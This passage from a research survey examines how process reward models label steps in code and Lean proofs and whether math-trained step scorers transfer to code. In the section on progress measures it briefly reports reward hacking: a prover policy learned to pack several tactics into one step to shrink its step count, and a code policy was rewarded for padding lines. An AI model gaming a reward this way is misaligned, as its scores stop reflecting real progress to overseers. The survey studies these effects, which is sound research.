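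Swapping operators produces a narrow range of errors. *Process-Supervised Reinforcement Learning for Code Generation* (Ye, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) uses a language model to rewrite each line instead, sometimes changing what the line does and sometimes only how it does it. The published version (Ye, 2025) also rewrites blocks of several lines. A rewrite is labeled positive if the program passes its tests and negative otherwise. A changed line is therefore positive if the program passes, whereas Ma and colleagues would label it neutral.

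Ye and colleagues found that some faulty lines passed all of MBPP's tests, which number only three per problem, so they had a language model write more. Their PRM-trained policy did better than policies trained with outcome supervision. The paper gives the margin as 5.1% in one passage and 4.4% in another. They acknowledge that the PRM and the ORM based on test results learned from different data, which makes the two hard to compare directly. The result supports the whole training recipe more than it supports step labels in particular.

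### Functions, plans and edits as steps

A line is a convenient unit because a newline marks where it ends. But some programs have hundreds of lines, and a single line may show little about whether the program will work. In *DreamPRM-Code*, Zhang, Qin and colleagues (2025) use functions as steps instead. They prompt the generator to put the main function first, then the helper functions it calls, each with a docstring (a short description of what the function does). In their example, the main function uses Dijkstra's algorithm, a standard method for finding shortest paths, with one helper to carry it out and another to build the graph.

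Docstrings are the closest thing in these methods to preconditions and postconditions. A reader could check a helper against its docstring without knowing the rest of the program. The main function is harder to check because it calls helpers that haven't been written yet, but a reader could still check whether it would work if each helper matched its docstring.

The labels in *DreamPRM-Code* don't ask either question. They start as Monte Carlo labels, so a flawless helper can get a low score because the main function chose the wrong algorithm. The method then corrects the labels using test results on finished programs:

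$$\theta^*(Y) = \arg\min_{\theta} L\big(f_\theta(X),\, Y\big) \qquad\qquad \min_{Y}\; L\big(f_{\theta^*(Y)}(X_{\text{meta}}),\, Y_{\text{meta}}\big)$$

Here f is the PRM and θ its parameters, X is the set of unfinished programs and Y their noisy labels, and $X_{\text{meta}}$ is the set of finished programs and $Y_{\text{meta}}$ their test results. The procedure updates the PRM using the current labels and measures how well the updated PRM predicts the test results. It then shifts the labels in the direction that would have improved those predictions, and repeats. The final labels are the ones that best help the PRM predict whether finished programs pass their tests. That is a sensible aim for ranking programs, but it doesn't make the labels more accurate about which functions are correct.

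For the main test, OpenAI's o4-mini-high wrote four solutions to each of 131 LiveCodeBench problems.

| Method of choosing a solution | Problems solved (%) |
|---|---|
| None (o4-mini-high alone) | 77.1 |
| ORM | 79.4 |
| Function-level PRM, uncorrected labels | 80.2 |
| Function-level PRM, corrected labels | 80.9 |

One problem is worth about 0.8 points. The full method therefore solved two more problems than the ORM, and correcting the labels accounts for one of them.

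The same team ran a larger test in *FunPRM* (Zhang, Qin and colleagues, 2026), using 454 LiveCodeBench problems and four other generators. The function-level PRM beat the ORM with every generator, by 0.9 to 2.7 points. It also beat the ORM in all four cases on a second benchmark, BigCodeBench. This consistency makes the results better evidence than the 131-problem test, although some of the gain may come from the prompt, which also changes how the generator writes its programs. Skywork-PRM, which scores code line by line, did worse than the ORM on LiveCodeBench with two of the five generators.

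A drawback of larger steps is that a PRM may have only one step to score, which makes it in effect an ORM. This was the case for some solutions to hard problems, which consisted of a single function. The summation program would also be a single step. Its tests would mark that step correct, and the loop would not be judged separately. Both function-level papers average the step scores instead of taking the minimum, which penalizes a solution less when a later function makes up for an odd-looking earlier one.

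*CodePRM* (Li, Dai and colleagues, 2025) treats the thoughts in a plan as the steps, rather than parts of the code. A model writes the plan first, and each thought's label is the average share of tests passed by the programs later generated from it. In the paper's example, three programs generated from one thought pass 52%, 0% and 10% of their tests, so the thought gets 0.21. The plan to "add up 1 to n in a loop" would score well as long as most programs written from it worked, even if some of their lines looked strange.

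Thoughts proved very hard to judge from their text alone. When Li and colleagues trained a PRM with only the problem and the thoughts, as developers usually do for mathematics, it chose among candidate solutions no better than chance. They suggest that a mathematical step often contains part of the calculation, so a reader can trace a wrong answer back to it, while a thought about code tends to be abstract. Their own PRM, which also receives the finished program and the results of running it, did much better. The two PRMs also differed in their labels (yes-or-no verdicts for one, average pass rates for the other), so the execution results may not explain the whole gap.

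When a program fails some of its tests, CodePRM finds the weakest thought behind it, and the generator rewrites that thought. Li and colleagues report that this outperformed other search methods on programming problems from APPS and Codeforces. *FunPRM* argues that CodePRM isn't really a PRM, because it needs execution results, which an unfinished program doesn't have. Whether to call it a PRM is partly a matter of taste, but the need for execution results does prevent CodePRM from guiding a program while it is being written.

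For coding agents, which repeatedly write, run and revise programs, a step can be a round of writing and running a program, as in *Reasoning Through Execution* (Yu and colleagues, 2025), or an edit to an existing program. Both are easier to test than a single line. There is usually a complete program before and after an edit, so tests can measure what changed. This measure is imperfect, because an edit that only prints a variable may reveal the bug without changing any test result.

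In Yu's method, a language model criticises and scores the candidates using the results of running them, without training a PRM. The paper reports 26.9% higher correctness across five models and three benchmarks. It also found feedback on finished programs more effective than line-level feedback, which it attributes to the reasoning being incomplete at the line level. A language model can also judge reasoning text without running anything, as in *ReCode* (2025), where one produced the preference data on reasoning used to train the reward model.

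### What tests miss

All the test-based labels inherit the faults of the tests, and researchers disagree about how serious those faults are. *DreamPRM-Code* treats test results as clean labels of a kind that mathematics lacks. Toshniwal, Ficek and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Generative Selection for Best-of-N*, say that tests are noisier than symbolic checks of mathematical answers. Both have a point, because a check of the final answer in algebra is nearly exact but doesn't test the reasoning. A test runs the solution itself, so there is no separate reasoning to check, but it covers only the inputs that someone thought to try.

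A wrong program can therefore pass by accident. Suppose the tests for the summation problem use only n = 0 and n = 3. The program `return 2 * n` passes both, returning 0 and 6, but it fails on other inputs, such as n = 4, where it returns 8 instead of 10. Toshniwal and colleagues note that a sound program can also fail because of a formatting or runtime problem.

Dai and colleagues consider accidental passes improbable because coding problems usually come with several tests, so they use their PRM to help a policy explore during training, not to catch flawed reasoning. Ye and colleagues' experience with MBPP shows that this assumption can fail when there are only three tests. It may well hold for Dai and colleagues' roughly 30,000 in-house problems, but whether it holds for other coding problems depends on their tests.

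Weak tests can cause more errors in step labels than in verdicts on whole programs. Suppose a model never completes a certain prefix correctly, but one in twenty of its wrong programs passes the tests. A verdict on one finished program is then wrong 5% of the time, while a rule that accepts the prefix if any of 20 completions passes is wrong 64% of the time. An average pass rate is much less affected, because the false passes raise it only from 0 to about 0.05.

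Good tests are hard to produce in bulk. Zhu, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *CODESCALER*, point out that problems written by language models often have no trusted solution to derive tests from, and that unusual inputs are especially likely to go untested. They trained an 8-billion-parameter model by reinforcement learning on 24,000 problems with verified tests, and it averaged 37.0% on four coding benchmarks. The same model trained instead on a synthetic set nearly twice as large averaged 33.5%. The two sets also contain different problems, so test quality may not be the only cause of the gap.

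Zhu and colleagues built a reward model for whole programs and got worse results when they counted a program as correct for passing more than 80% of its tests than when they required it to pass all of them. A program that passes most tests may have a basic flaw that only the remaining tests reveal. This could also affect CodePRM's labels, which average the share of tests passed, but none of the work described here makes the same comparison for steps.

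A program can also pass its tests but run too slowly to meet its specification. The summation loop performs n additions, while the formula n(n + 1)/2 takes about the same time for any moderately large n. Both programs pass if the tests stop at n = 1,000, but if the specification requires an answer within a second for n = 1,000,000,000,000, the loop fails even though every value it computes is right. The mistake was the decision to use a loop, not any single line, so it is easier to label in a plan than in the code. Yu's method records running time and other measurements alongside correctness, and the paper reports that the resulting programs were 42.2% more efficient.

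## What makes a step of a formal proof correct?

A formal proof covers every case, while unit tests check a program only on the inputs that someone chose. People write formal proofs in a proof assistant, a program that keeps track of what remains to prove and rejects any step that breaks the rules of logic. Most of the work described below uses the proof assistant Lean.

Lean accepts some steps that make the proof impossible to finish, so its acceptance of a single step is a much weaker guarantee than its acceptance of a whole proof. A checker like this therefore doesn't supply perfect step labels.

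### Goals, tactics and the kernel

A Lean proof begins with a goal (the statement to prove) and some hypotheses (facts that the proof may use). The user enters commands called tactics, which can close a goal, replace it with a new one or split it into several. The proof is complete when no goals remain.

*HyperTree Proof Search for Neural Theorem Proving* (Lample, Lachaux and colleagues, 2022) gives an example of proving n + k ≤ m + k from the hypothesis n ≤ m. The tactic `induction k` splits the goal in two. The first new goal is the case k = 0, which the hypothesis n ≤ m closes. The second is the step from k to k + 1, which a library theorem reduces to the induction hypothesis.

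Tactics work backwards, from the desired conclusion towards known facts. When Lean accepts a tactic, it has checked that the old goal would follow from the new ones, but not that the new ones are true.

The tactics also build a proof term, a data structure that encodes the whole argument from axioms to conclusion (Hubert, Mehta and colleagues, 2025, *Olympiad-level formal mathematical reasoning with reinforcement learning*). A core part of Lean called the kernel checks this term. The kernel's check decides whether Lean accepts the proof, because tactics are programs that sometimes build incorrect proofs. Lample and colleagues therefore ran the kernel after every tactic. *REAP* (Wang, Ren and colleagues, 2026) replays each finished proof from the start and checks it again. It also blocks `sorry`, a placeholder that closes any goal without proving it.

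A "correct" step could have any of four properties:

- *acceptance*: Lean runs the tactic without an error
- *provability*: a proof of the remaining goals exists
- *progress*: the step brings the proof closer to completion
- *faithfulness*: the formal statement means what the informal problem meant

Lean immediately checks whether it accepts a step. Whether the remaining goals are provable is settled once the proof is finished and the kernel approves it. Until then, provability and progress towards a proof are matters of judgement. Faithfulness to the intended theorem depends on how someone wrote the formal statement before the first tactic, so it isn't really a property of a step.

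### An accepted step that leads nowhere

Let P and Q be any two statements. The hypothesis is Q, and the goal is "P or Q". This proof works:

```lean
example (P Q : Prop) (hq : Q) : P ∨ Q := by
  right
  exact hq
```

The tactic `right` changes the goal to Q, and `exact hq` closes that goal with the hypothesis. Lean would also accept `left` as the first tactic, because a proof of P would also prove "P or Q". But the goal would then be P, and the hypothesis doesn't help prove P. If P were "4 is even", the proof could still succeed. For an arbitrary P it can't, because the same proof would then work for "4 is odd".

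`left` is a good step by the validity standard from algebra, since the inference behind it is sound. In algebra, a sound but useless line does little harm because the solver can go back to the earlier lines. In a program, a later line can overwrite a bad value. In a formal proof, however, `left` replaces the original goal, and the only remedy is to delete the tactic and try another.

Lean can also report an error on a later line than the one that caused it. Suppose a model tries to prove P ∨ Q by writing `left` followed by `exact hq`. Lean accepts `left` and reports an error at `exact hq`, because `hq` proves Q and the goal is now P. A labeller who follows the first-error rule would mark the second line as wrong, although the bad choice was `left`.

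No algorithm can decide provability for every goal that Lean can express. A prover can show that a goal is provable by proving it, and can sometimes show that it is false by proving its negation. AlphaProof, built by Hubert and colleagues at Google DeepMind, attempts both proofs and disproofs in training. Lample and colleagues' system instead marks a goal "invalid" when every tactic it tried either failed or left at least one goal that was itself invalid, so a goal marked invalid may still be provable with tactics the system didn't try.

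### Rewarding accepted tactics

Acceptance is easy to record, so it can be used as a training reward. *Process-Verified Reinforcement Learning for Theorem Proving via Lean* (Kim and Yun, 2026) does this without training a PRM. Every tactic in a successful proof earns 1. In a failed proof, each tactic before the first error earns −0.05, and the tactic with the error and each one after it earn −0.1.

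In the failed attempt above, `left` would get −0.05 and `exact hq` −0.1. Kim and Yun then subtract from each score the share of attempts at the same theorem that succeeded. If half succeeded, `left` gets −0.55, `exact hq` −0.60 and each tactic in a successful proof +0.50. The outcome of the whole proof therefore affects a tactic's score far more than whether Lean accepted that tactic.

They apply this reward only to the first token of each tactic. That token is usually the start of the tactic's name, so it is where the model chooses between `left` and `right`. They apply a separate reward for the outcome to every token. They trained a 7-billion-parameter prover called STP-Lean and tested it on MiniF2F, a set of competition problems, and ProofNet, a set of undergraduate problems. The table shows the percentage of problems solved within 32 or 64 attempts.

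| Training | MiniF2F, 32 | MiniF2F, 64 | ProofNet, 32 | ProofNet, 64 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No further training | 55.9 | 56.7 | 17.2 | 19.1 |
| Outcome reward only | 55.7 | 57.9 | 17.4 | 19.0 |
| Outcome and tactic rewards | 57.1 | 59.2 | 18.6 | 19.0 |
| Both, without the first-error rule | 56.4 | 58.2 | 17.4 | 18.3 |
| Both, with equal penalties | 57.7 | 58.7 | 17.6 | 18.1 |

Tactic rewards helped slightly in three of the four columns. MiniF2F's test set has 244 problems, so the 1.3-point gain over outcome rewards at 64 attempts is about three problems.

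The last row is the most informative for step supervision because its equal penalties give every tactic in a failed proof the same reward, whether or not Lean accepted it. On MiniF2F, this version did slightly better than the full method at 32 attempts and slightly worse at 64. On ProofNet, it did about a point worse at both. Much of the MiniF2F gain may therefore come from putting extra weight on the first token of each tactic, and little from whether Lean accepted the tactic.

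The number of goals is another signal that is easy to compute. *Leanabell-Prover-V2* (2025) tried rewarding tactics according to how they changed this number, and this did slightly worse than rewarding success or failure alone. The examples above suggest why. `left` and `right` each replace one goal with one goal, so the count doesn't distinguish them. `induction k` raises the count from one to two, although it is the key step in that proof.

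### Learning a score for partial proofs

A prover that searches has to choose which unfinished proof to extend next. Lean already rejects tactics that don't run, so a PRM that had only learned to spot invalid steps would add little. The search still needs an estimate of provability or progress. Both are closer to the success chance that Monte Carlo labels measure in mathematics than to the validity that human annotators mark, so a PRM trained on Monte Carlo labels might be more useful to a prover than one trained on human labels.

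Researchers were training such scores before PRMs became popular. GPT-f, a prover based on a language model, already had a learned value function for goals in *Generative Language Modeling for Automated Theorem Proving* (2020). It used an outcome objective, which predicts whether the search will succeed in proving a goal. Polu, Han and colleagues (2022), in *Formal Mathematics Statement Curriculum Learning*, replaced this with a proof-size objective. Their model sorts each goal into one of 11 buckets. Bucket 0 holds goals that the search never proved, bucket 1 holds goals that took more than 20 tactics, and buckets 2 to 10 hold progressively shorter proofs. If $p_b$ is the probability that the model gives to bucket b, the goal's value is the average bucket number, scaled to run from 0 to 1:

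$$v = \frac{1}{10}\sum_{b=0}^{10} b\,p_b$$

This mixes provability with progress. A goal that is equally likely to be hopeless or trivial scores 0.5, as does one that will certainly take about a dozen tactics. The labels are also noisy, because bucket 0 includes provable goals that the search never explored. Even so, the model proved slightly more held-out theorems from Mathlib, Lean's main library, in a single attempt with the new objective (56.3%) than with the old one (55.6%).

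Polu and colleagues also found that the benefit transferred poorly within Lean. Their first round of training on Mathlib proofs, which included the value function, raised the share of held-out Mathlib theorems proved in a single attempt from 46.7% to 56.3%. On MiniF2F, that share went from 28.4% to 28.5%, although with eight attempts it rose from 33.6% to 35.5%. The round also taught the model new tactics, so the Mathlib gain didn't come only from the value function. Performance on MiniF2F did improve after further rounds of search and training.

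Lample and colleagues' HyperTree Proof Search (HTPS) predicts only whether a goal is provable. If a tactic leaves several goals, the system multiplies their scores, because all of them must be proved, so two goals with scores of 0.9 and 0.5 have a combined score of 0.45. A good score would be close to 0 for the goal that `left` leaves and close to 1 for the one that `right` leaves.

The training target is 1 for a goal that the search proved, 0 for one it marked invalid, and the search's running estimate for any other goal. Lample and colleagues also tried a target of 0 for every unproved goal, which treats them all as unprovable. On Equations, a simple environment they built for proving identities, this solved 63.1% of the problems, fewer than the running estimate (78.1%) or using no score at all (65.6%).

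More recent systems often predict the remaining length of the proof. AlphaProof gives a reward of −1 for each tactic and counts only the longest branch, so if one goal needs 3 more tactics and another needs 10, the value is −10. *LeanProgress* (George, Huang and colleagues, 2025) trained a 1.3-billion-parameter model to predict the number of remaining steps from the current goals and the tactics so far. The model was exactly right for 75.8% of test states and had a mean error of 3.15 steps, so its wrong predictions were off by about 13 steps on average.

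George and colleagues combined this prediction with the log-probability that the prover's language model gave to the tactics. The best weighting they tried gave the prediction a weight of 0.2 and raised the share of Mathlib theorems proved from 41.4% to 45.2%. Using the prediction alone lowered the share to 18.5%. One likely reason is that the training data came only from successful proofs and so included no dead ends. The model would still predict some finite number of steps for the unprovable goal that `left` leaves.

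The next table compares the same systems with and without their learned scores. The benchmarks and search budgets differ between rows, so only the two figures within a row are comparable. Metamath is a proof system whose only rule is substitution.

| System | Score predicts | Test | Without score (%) | With score (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lample and colleagues | provability | Metamath | 52.2 | 57.4 |
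| Lample and colleagues | provability | Equations | 65.6 | 78.1 |
| George and colleagues | remaining steps | Mathlib | 41.4 | 45.2 |
| Wang and colleagues | remaining steps | MiniF2F | 79.1 | 79.9 |

The gain in the last row is only two problems out of 244. Wang and colleagues switched the score off only at test time, after their 1.7-billion-parameter model had learned from searches that used it. On problems solved both with and without the score, using it shortened the proofs a little, from 17.4 tactics to 16.5.

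Their results also show how a policy can game a measure of progress that counts steps. On 151 problems that the model could solve both before and after reinforcement learning, the average proof shrank from 21.7 steps to 5.2, partly because the model had learned to pack several tactics into one step. The typical step grew from 19 characters to 66, and Lean took more than three times as long to run it. Multiplying the averages suggests that the number of tactics named in a proof fell from about 30 to 15, a smaller drop than the step count implies. The policy that Dai and colleagues trained to write code had the opposite incentive, because extra lines increased its reward.

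Two other systems score partial proofs during search. *VERITAS* (2026) keeps the part of a rejected proof that Lean has confirmed, and a critic then scores it and drops it if it looks infeasible. In the failed attempt above, `left` would pass Lean's check, so the critic would have to recognise that P can't be proved. *Compile to Compress* (2026) describes a Putnam competition problem on which search took 5 expansions when guided by a learned value and 45 when choices were random. One example is little evidence of how often scoring helps this much.

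### Does the statement mean what it should?

A formal proof can pass every check without proving the intended claim. Suppose the problem is to show that the square of every negative integer is positive, and someone declares x as a natural number with the hypothesis x < 0. No natural number is below zero, so the hypothesis is contradictory and anything follows from it. Lean would accept a proof that x² is positive, but it would also accept a proof that x = 7, and neither would prove anything about negative integers.

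How much a mistranslation matters depends on how the formal statement is used. Hubert and colleagues had a language model translate about 1 million problems into around 80 million formal statements for AlphaProof's training. They kept unfaithful translations because even a mistranslated statement gives the system something to prove or disprove. For testing, they used problems that people had formalised by hand and a corrected version of MiniF2F.

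Faithfulness also matters when a formal check is used to verify reasoning written in prose. Chen, Zhou and Zhang (2026), in *Learning to Generate Formally Verifiable Step-by-Step Logic Reasoning via Structured Formal Intermediaries*, point out that the prose can be unsound even when every formal step passes, because the formal version may not cover everything in the prose.

### One identity under three standards

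In school algebra, a − b + b = a for any numbers a and b. This fails for Lean's natural numbers because subtraction stops at zero, so 2 − 3 is 0 and 2 − 3 + 3 is 3. Declaring the numbers as integers restores the identity, as does assuming that b is at most a.

The identity also fails in floating-point arithmetic, which most programs use for decimals. The usual format keeps about 16 significant digits, so 10⁻²⁰ − 1 rounds to −1. Adding 1 then gives 0 instead of 10⁻²⁰.

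In all three settings, 5 − 3 + 3 = 5, so a few ordinary examples wouldn't reveal the difference. A PRM that had learned from algebra to approve simplifying a − b + b to a would be wrong to do so in the other two settings, even if the line looked exactly the same.

| Setting | Does a − b + b = a hold? | What is checked | By whom | When | What escapes the check |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| School algebra | Yes | Whether each line follows from the rules of algebra | A human annotator or a language model | After the solution is written | Errors the reader overlooks and assumptions nobody stated |
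| Lean's natural numbers | No: 2 − 3 + 3 = 3 | Whether the proof term proves the exact formal statement | Lean's kernel | When the proof is finished, or after each tactic in some systems | A statement that doesn't mean what the problem meant |
| Floating-point code | No: 10⁻²⁰ − 1 + 1 = 0 | Whether the outputs are right on chosen inputs | Unit tests | When the finished program runs | Inputs that nobody tried |

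## Do math step labels help with code, and code labels with math?

A PRM trained on mathematics can help choose between programs, sometimes more than one trained on code. *From Mathematical Reasoning to Code* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2025) provides the most direct comparison, using two PRMs built on the same language model, Qwen2.5-72B. One was trained on filtered mathematical step labels from PRM800K and Math-Shepherd. The other was trained on solutions to programming problems from TACO, APPS and CodeContests. A language model wrote the reasoning and code for those solutions, and a language model labelled the steps.

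Each PRM then picked one program for every problem in four benchmarks. HumanEval+ and MBPP+ are versions of HumanEval and MBPP with stricter tests. Two sizes of Qwen2.5-Coder each wrote eight candidate programs per problem, and QwQ-32B-Preview, a reasoning model, wrote four. The table shows the percentage of problems solved.

| Generator | Benchmark | One sample | Majority voting | Math PRM | Code PRM |
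|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coder-7B | HumanEval+ | 81.1 | 81.5 | 86.0 | 84.2 |
| Coder-7B | MBPP+ | 72.2 | 73.7 | 77.3 | 78.6 |
| Coder-7B | LiveCodeBench | 14.2 | 15.6 | 22.6 | 18.7 |
| Coder-7B | BigCodeBench | 49.0 | 50.7 | 54.2 | 52.3 |
| Coder-32B | HumanEval+ | 82.9 | 85.8 | 91.5 | 89.0 |
| Coder-32B | MBPP+ | 77.0 | 77.6 | 78.8 | 78.4 |
| Coder-32B | LiveCodeBench | 25.8 | 28.2 | 30.3 | 29.7 |
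| Coder-32B | BigCodeBench | 57.5 | 59.4 | 60.1 | 60.1 |
| QwQ | HumanEval+ | 84.8 | 86.8 | 89.6 | 86.0 |
| QwQ | MBPP+ | 70.9 | 76.0 | 76.2 | 79.6 |
| QwQ | LiveCodeBench | 36.1 | 40.1 | 41.9 | 41.9 |
| QwQ | BigCodeBench | 54.3 | 54.6 | 54.2 | 53.1 |

The math PRM beat the code PRM in 8 of the 12 comparisons, lost in 2 and tied in 2. On average it scored 4.7 points above a single sample, 2.7 above majority voting and 0.9 above the code PRM. Chen and colleagues conclude that the two PRMs perform comparably on code. In the abstract of the conference version, Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026) go further and suggest "robust cross-domain generalization".

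"Comparably" is a fair description, because the math PRM's lead is too small to show that math labels are better. On HumanEval+, its three leads are three, four and six problems. If the PRMs were equally good, ten independent comparisons would split at least as unevenly as 8 to 2 about 11% of the time. These comparisons also aren't independent, since the same PRMs judge the same problems several times.

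### Were the code labels any good?

A math PRM could match a code PRM because math labels transfer well to code, or because the code labels were poor. The math labels began as human verdicts and Monte Carlo estimates, and Chen and colleagues kept only steps where several language models agreed on the error's location. For code, they say only that a language model annotated the solutions. All three programming collections come with unit tests, which could have caught labels that marked failing programs as correct, but they don't mention using the tests for this. They report that each math set contributed 400,000 examples but don't give the size of the code training set.

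The code PRM did worse than majority voting in two of the comparisons across three generators, both with QwQ, and beat it by only 1.8 points on average. Other code labels might have produced a better PRM. Dai and colleagues' code PRM helped or hurt depending on which labelled programs it was trained on, so one code PRM is weak evidence about code supervision in general.

Majority voting is also an easy baseline to beat on programs. In *Keep the Lineages Alive*, Ahmadi, Azizi and colleagues (2026) counted two programs as votes for the same answer only if they were identical after normalising their form. In one set-up with 16 solutions per problem, voting solved 44.4% of 500 MATH problems, while taking the generator's most confident solution solved 39.2%. On HumanEval, both rules solved 41.5%, and a reward model for code choosing from the same 16 programs reached 56.1%. Chen and colleagues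 don't explain when two programs counted as the same answer. A tougher baseline would run the candidates on a few inputs and vote on their outputs.

The most serious gap is that Chen and colleagues didn't isolate the backbone's contribution. They didn't ask Qwen2.5-72B to judge the programs without step training, or train an ORM on the same math solutions. If both PRMs' skill came mostly from the backbone, that would explain why they scored so similarly.

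They also did not test whether the math PRM could find the faulty step in a program. They list error detection as one of their two aims, but their code results only cover choosing between finished solutions. Testing error detection in code is feasible. *Enhancing Bug-Exposing Test Generation via Step-Level Credit Assignment and Self-Distillation* (2026) trains a PRM on the reasoning behind tests meant to expose a bug, and checks it against human-verified step labels. The PRM was right about 77.1% of the steps. Its precision and recall imply that about 57% of the steps were correct, so a model that approved every step would have been right about 57% of the time. Running a math PRM on the same labels would show much more about transfer than another ranking experiment.

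The benefit also shrinks as the generator improves. The math PRM's average margin over majority voting was 4.7 points with the 7-billion-parameter generator, 2.4 with the 32-billion-parameter one and 1.1 with QwQ. Some of the drop with QwQ is probably due to having four candidates instead of eight. Still, all three generators date from 2024, and code models have improved a great deal since then.

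### What similar gradients can show

Chen and colleagues also looked for evidence that the math PRM rewards the same kind of reasoning in both domains. They took a reference model F with weights θ and calculated, for each weight and each response s,

$$A(s)_i = \left|\,\theta_i \cdot \frac{\partial F(s)}{\partial \theta_i}\,\right|$$

This approximates how much the model's output would change if the weight were set to zero. Together, the values form a kind of fingerprint of the weights that matter for that response. To compare two sets of responses, the team compared their fingerprints in pairs, using what is essentially a cosine similarity:

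$$\text{similarity}(s_1, s_2) = \frac{A(s_1)\cdot A(s_2)}{\lVert A(s_1)\rVert\,\lVert A(s_2)\rVert}$$

They applied this to responses from the 32-billion-parameter Coder model, with and without selection by the math PRM.

| | All code responses | Code responses chosen by the PRM |
|---|---|---|
| All math responses | 26.75 | 29.42 |
| Math responses chosen by the PRM | 29.07 | 30.95 |

The responses the PRM selects resemble each other more across the two domains. Chen and colleagues take this as a sign that the PRM favours similar underlying patterns. They give an example in which it scores responses higher when they include rethinking.

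But the measure doesn't depend on whether a response is right. A PRM that gave higher scores to long or tidy answers could produce the same table. A useful control would be to measure the similarity of responses that pass their tests, or of responses chosen by length alone.

The numbers also fit the shared-pattern reading less well than they first seem to. If the PRM selected for the same extra feature in both domains, selecting on both sides would put that feature in both fingerprints and raise the average similarity by more than the sum of the two separate rises. The separate rises were 2.32 and 2.67, which add up to 4.99, but selecting on both sides raised the similarity by only 4.20.

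### A verifier that writes out its checks

The PRMs in that comparison are discriminative, meaning they output only a score. In *Process Reward Models That Think*, Khalifa, Agarwal and colleagues (2025) built ThinkPRM, a generative verifier that writes out its reasoning about each step before giving a verdict. To make training data, they prompted QwQ to check solutions from PRM800K and kept 1,000 checks in which every verdict matched the human label. Those checks used about 8,000 step labels. For comparison, they trained a discriminative PRM on the same backbone with all 712,000 labels in their version of PRM800K.

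ThinkPRM and the discriminative PRM had both trained only on mathematics, but ThinkPRM was better at choosing programs for 200 LiveCodeBench problems, leading by 4.5 percentage points, or nine problems. On 86 PhD-level physics questions from GPQA-Diamond, a multiple-choice science test, it led by 8 points, or about seven questions. That lead came mainly from the harder questions. The discriminative PRM's accuracy on physics dropped substantially when it had 32 answers to choose from, presumably because a larger pool gave it more chances to overrate a wrong one.

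Khalifa and colleagues conclude that discriminative PRMs are fragile outside their training domain. They also found that the 7-billion-parameter math PRM released by Zhang and colleagues struggled on LiveCodeBench. Chen and colleagues' discriminative PRM, which was ten times the size, did well on that benchmark, so the weakness may be confined to smaller models.

We can learn little from the comparison about how much the math labels helped, because both verifiers learned from them. Khalifa and colleagues report that ThinkPRM also beats its untrained backbone, but the margin they give (7.2% on part of ProcessBench) is for mathematics.

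Their account of the training suggests that much of the gain came from teaching the verifier to complete its checks. Without training, the reasoning models often solved the problem themselves instead of checking the solution, or got stuck in loops until they ran out of tokens. Training on 1,000 checks largely fixed this for most of the models. Learning to complete a check should help in any domain, even if the verifier learns nothing new about what makes a step correct.

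The step labels mattered within mathematics. When the team selected checks by the final answer instead of the step labels, they kept almost twice as many (128,000 against 65,000), but the resulting verifier was substantially worse. Repeating that comparison on code would show whether the benefit of step labels carries over.

### A math PRM guiding unfinished programs

In a newer test, from October 2026, Ahmadi and colleagues use a math PRM to score partly written programs. Diffusion language models write the programs, starting with fully masked text and filling it in block by block. The method develops 16 partial solutions at once. Between blocks, it can copy the promising ones and drop others, a step called resampling.

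The method can use the generator's own confidence or an outside PRM to identify promising partial solutions. Ahmadi and colleagues used Zhang and colleagues' released math PRM, which did poorly in the ThinkPRM experiments. A partial solution with an average PRM step score of p gets a weight of p/(1 − p), so an average of 0.9 counts nine times as much as an average of 0.5.

The next table shows the percentage of problems solved when the generator's most confident solution is the final choice. "Diverse" resampling is the team's own method, which keeps more of the weaker candidates. The math rows are for the generator LLaDA-1.5, and the PRM-guided code results appear to be too.

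| Benchmark | Standard, own confidence | Standard, math PRM | Diverse, own confidence | Diverse, math PRM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH (500 problems) | 41.8 | 48.8 | 39.2 | 43.6 |
| GSM8K | 82.7 | 88.0 | 83.5 | 85.6 |
| HumanEval | 43.3 | 50.0 | 41.5 | 42.7 |
| MBPP | 40.5 | 42.7 | 40.9 | 41.5 |

The math PRM did better than the generator's confidence in every pairing. With standard resampling, it gained nearly as much on HumanEval (6.7 points) as on MATH (7.0). The other code gains were only 0.6 to 2.2 points.

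Ahmadi and colleagues ran the code experiment to test their resampling method, not transfer, and they describe the PRM as strongly out of distribution on Python. They didn't test an outside model without step training, so judgments from any competent 7-billion-parameter model might have helped as much. Still, the result suggests that small discriminative math PRMs can be useful on code.

They used a math PRM partly because there was no suitable alternative. Nearly all the open code reward models they found in September 2026 score only finished programs. The two they found that score steps had no declared licence, and one was built for agents that edit code repositories. This shortage makes it hard to repeat Chen and colleagues' comparison using a stronger code PRM.

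Some researchers apply the method to code with new labels. *Step-wise Rubric Rewards for LLM Reasoning* (2026) first develops its rewards for mathematics, then writes new grading criteria for 12,000 programming problems. With the criteria, judge and training data held constant, applying the criteria to each step instead of the whole response raised scores on four code benchmarks by 0.2 to 1.5 points. This is evidence that step-level credit can help in code, but the code training used no math labels.

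### From code to mathematics

The main results on transfer from code to math don't use step labels on code. *ReCode* comes closest, with a reward model that judges the reasoning behind a program. Its training data came from a language model that wrote reasoning for coding problems and then produced better and worse versions, for instance by removing redundant steps or adding a factual error. The reward model learned to score the better text in each pair higher, but it gives one score to the whole text rather than scoring each step.

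The team then used this reward model, without retraining it on mathematics, to train Qwen2.5-Math-7B on 17,000 math problems. The total reward was

$$R = R_{\text{format}} + R_{\text{outcome}} + \mathbb{1}[R_{\text{outcome}} = 1]\cdot R_{\text{reasoning}}$$

The reasoning score, between 0 and 1, counts only if the final answer is right, so the policy earns no reward for polished reasoning that leads to a wrong answer.

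| Training | MATH (500 problems) | Minerva Math | AIME 2024 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Without reasoning reward | 83.0 | 34.2 | 26.7 | 48.0 |
| With reasoning reward | 83.0 | 38.2 | 33.3 | 51.5 |

The average rose by 3.5 points, a relative gain of 7.4%. More than 60% of that gain came from solving two more of the 30 AIME problems. The MATH score didn't change.

Some of the improvement may have come from having any extra score at all. The training algorithm compares several attempts at the same problem, so if every attempt is right, the outcome reward gives it nothing to learn from. A reasoning score separates those attempts and lets training continue. In the code experiments, the team's own reward model worked better than a general-purpose one. The same comparison in mathematics would help show whether the improvement came from learning from code.

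The reward model's own test scores are hard to interpret. After training on code, the 7-billion-parameter version's accuracy rose from 65.8% to 99.8% on the math pairs in RewardBench, a test of whether reward models prefer the better of two responses. On 219 hand-checked pairs of reasoning about code, it rose from 53.8% to only 62.6%. A model that is right less than two-thirds of the time in its own domain is unlikely to judge mathematics almost perfectly, so the math pairs are probably easy to tell apart.

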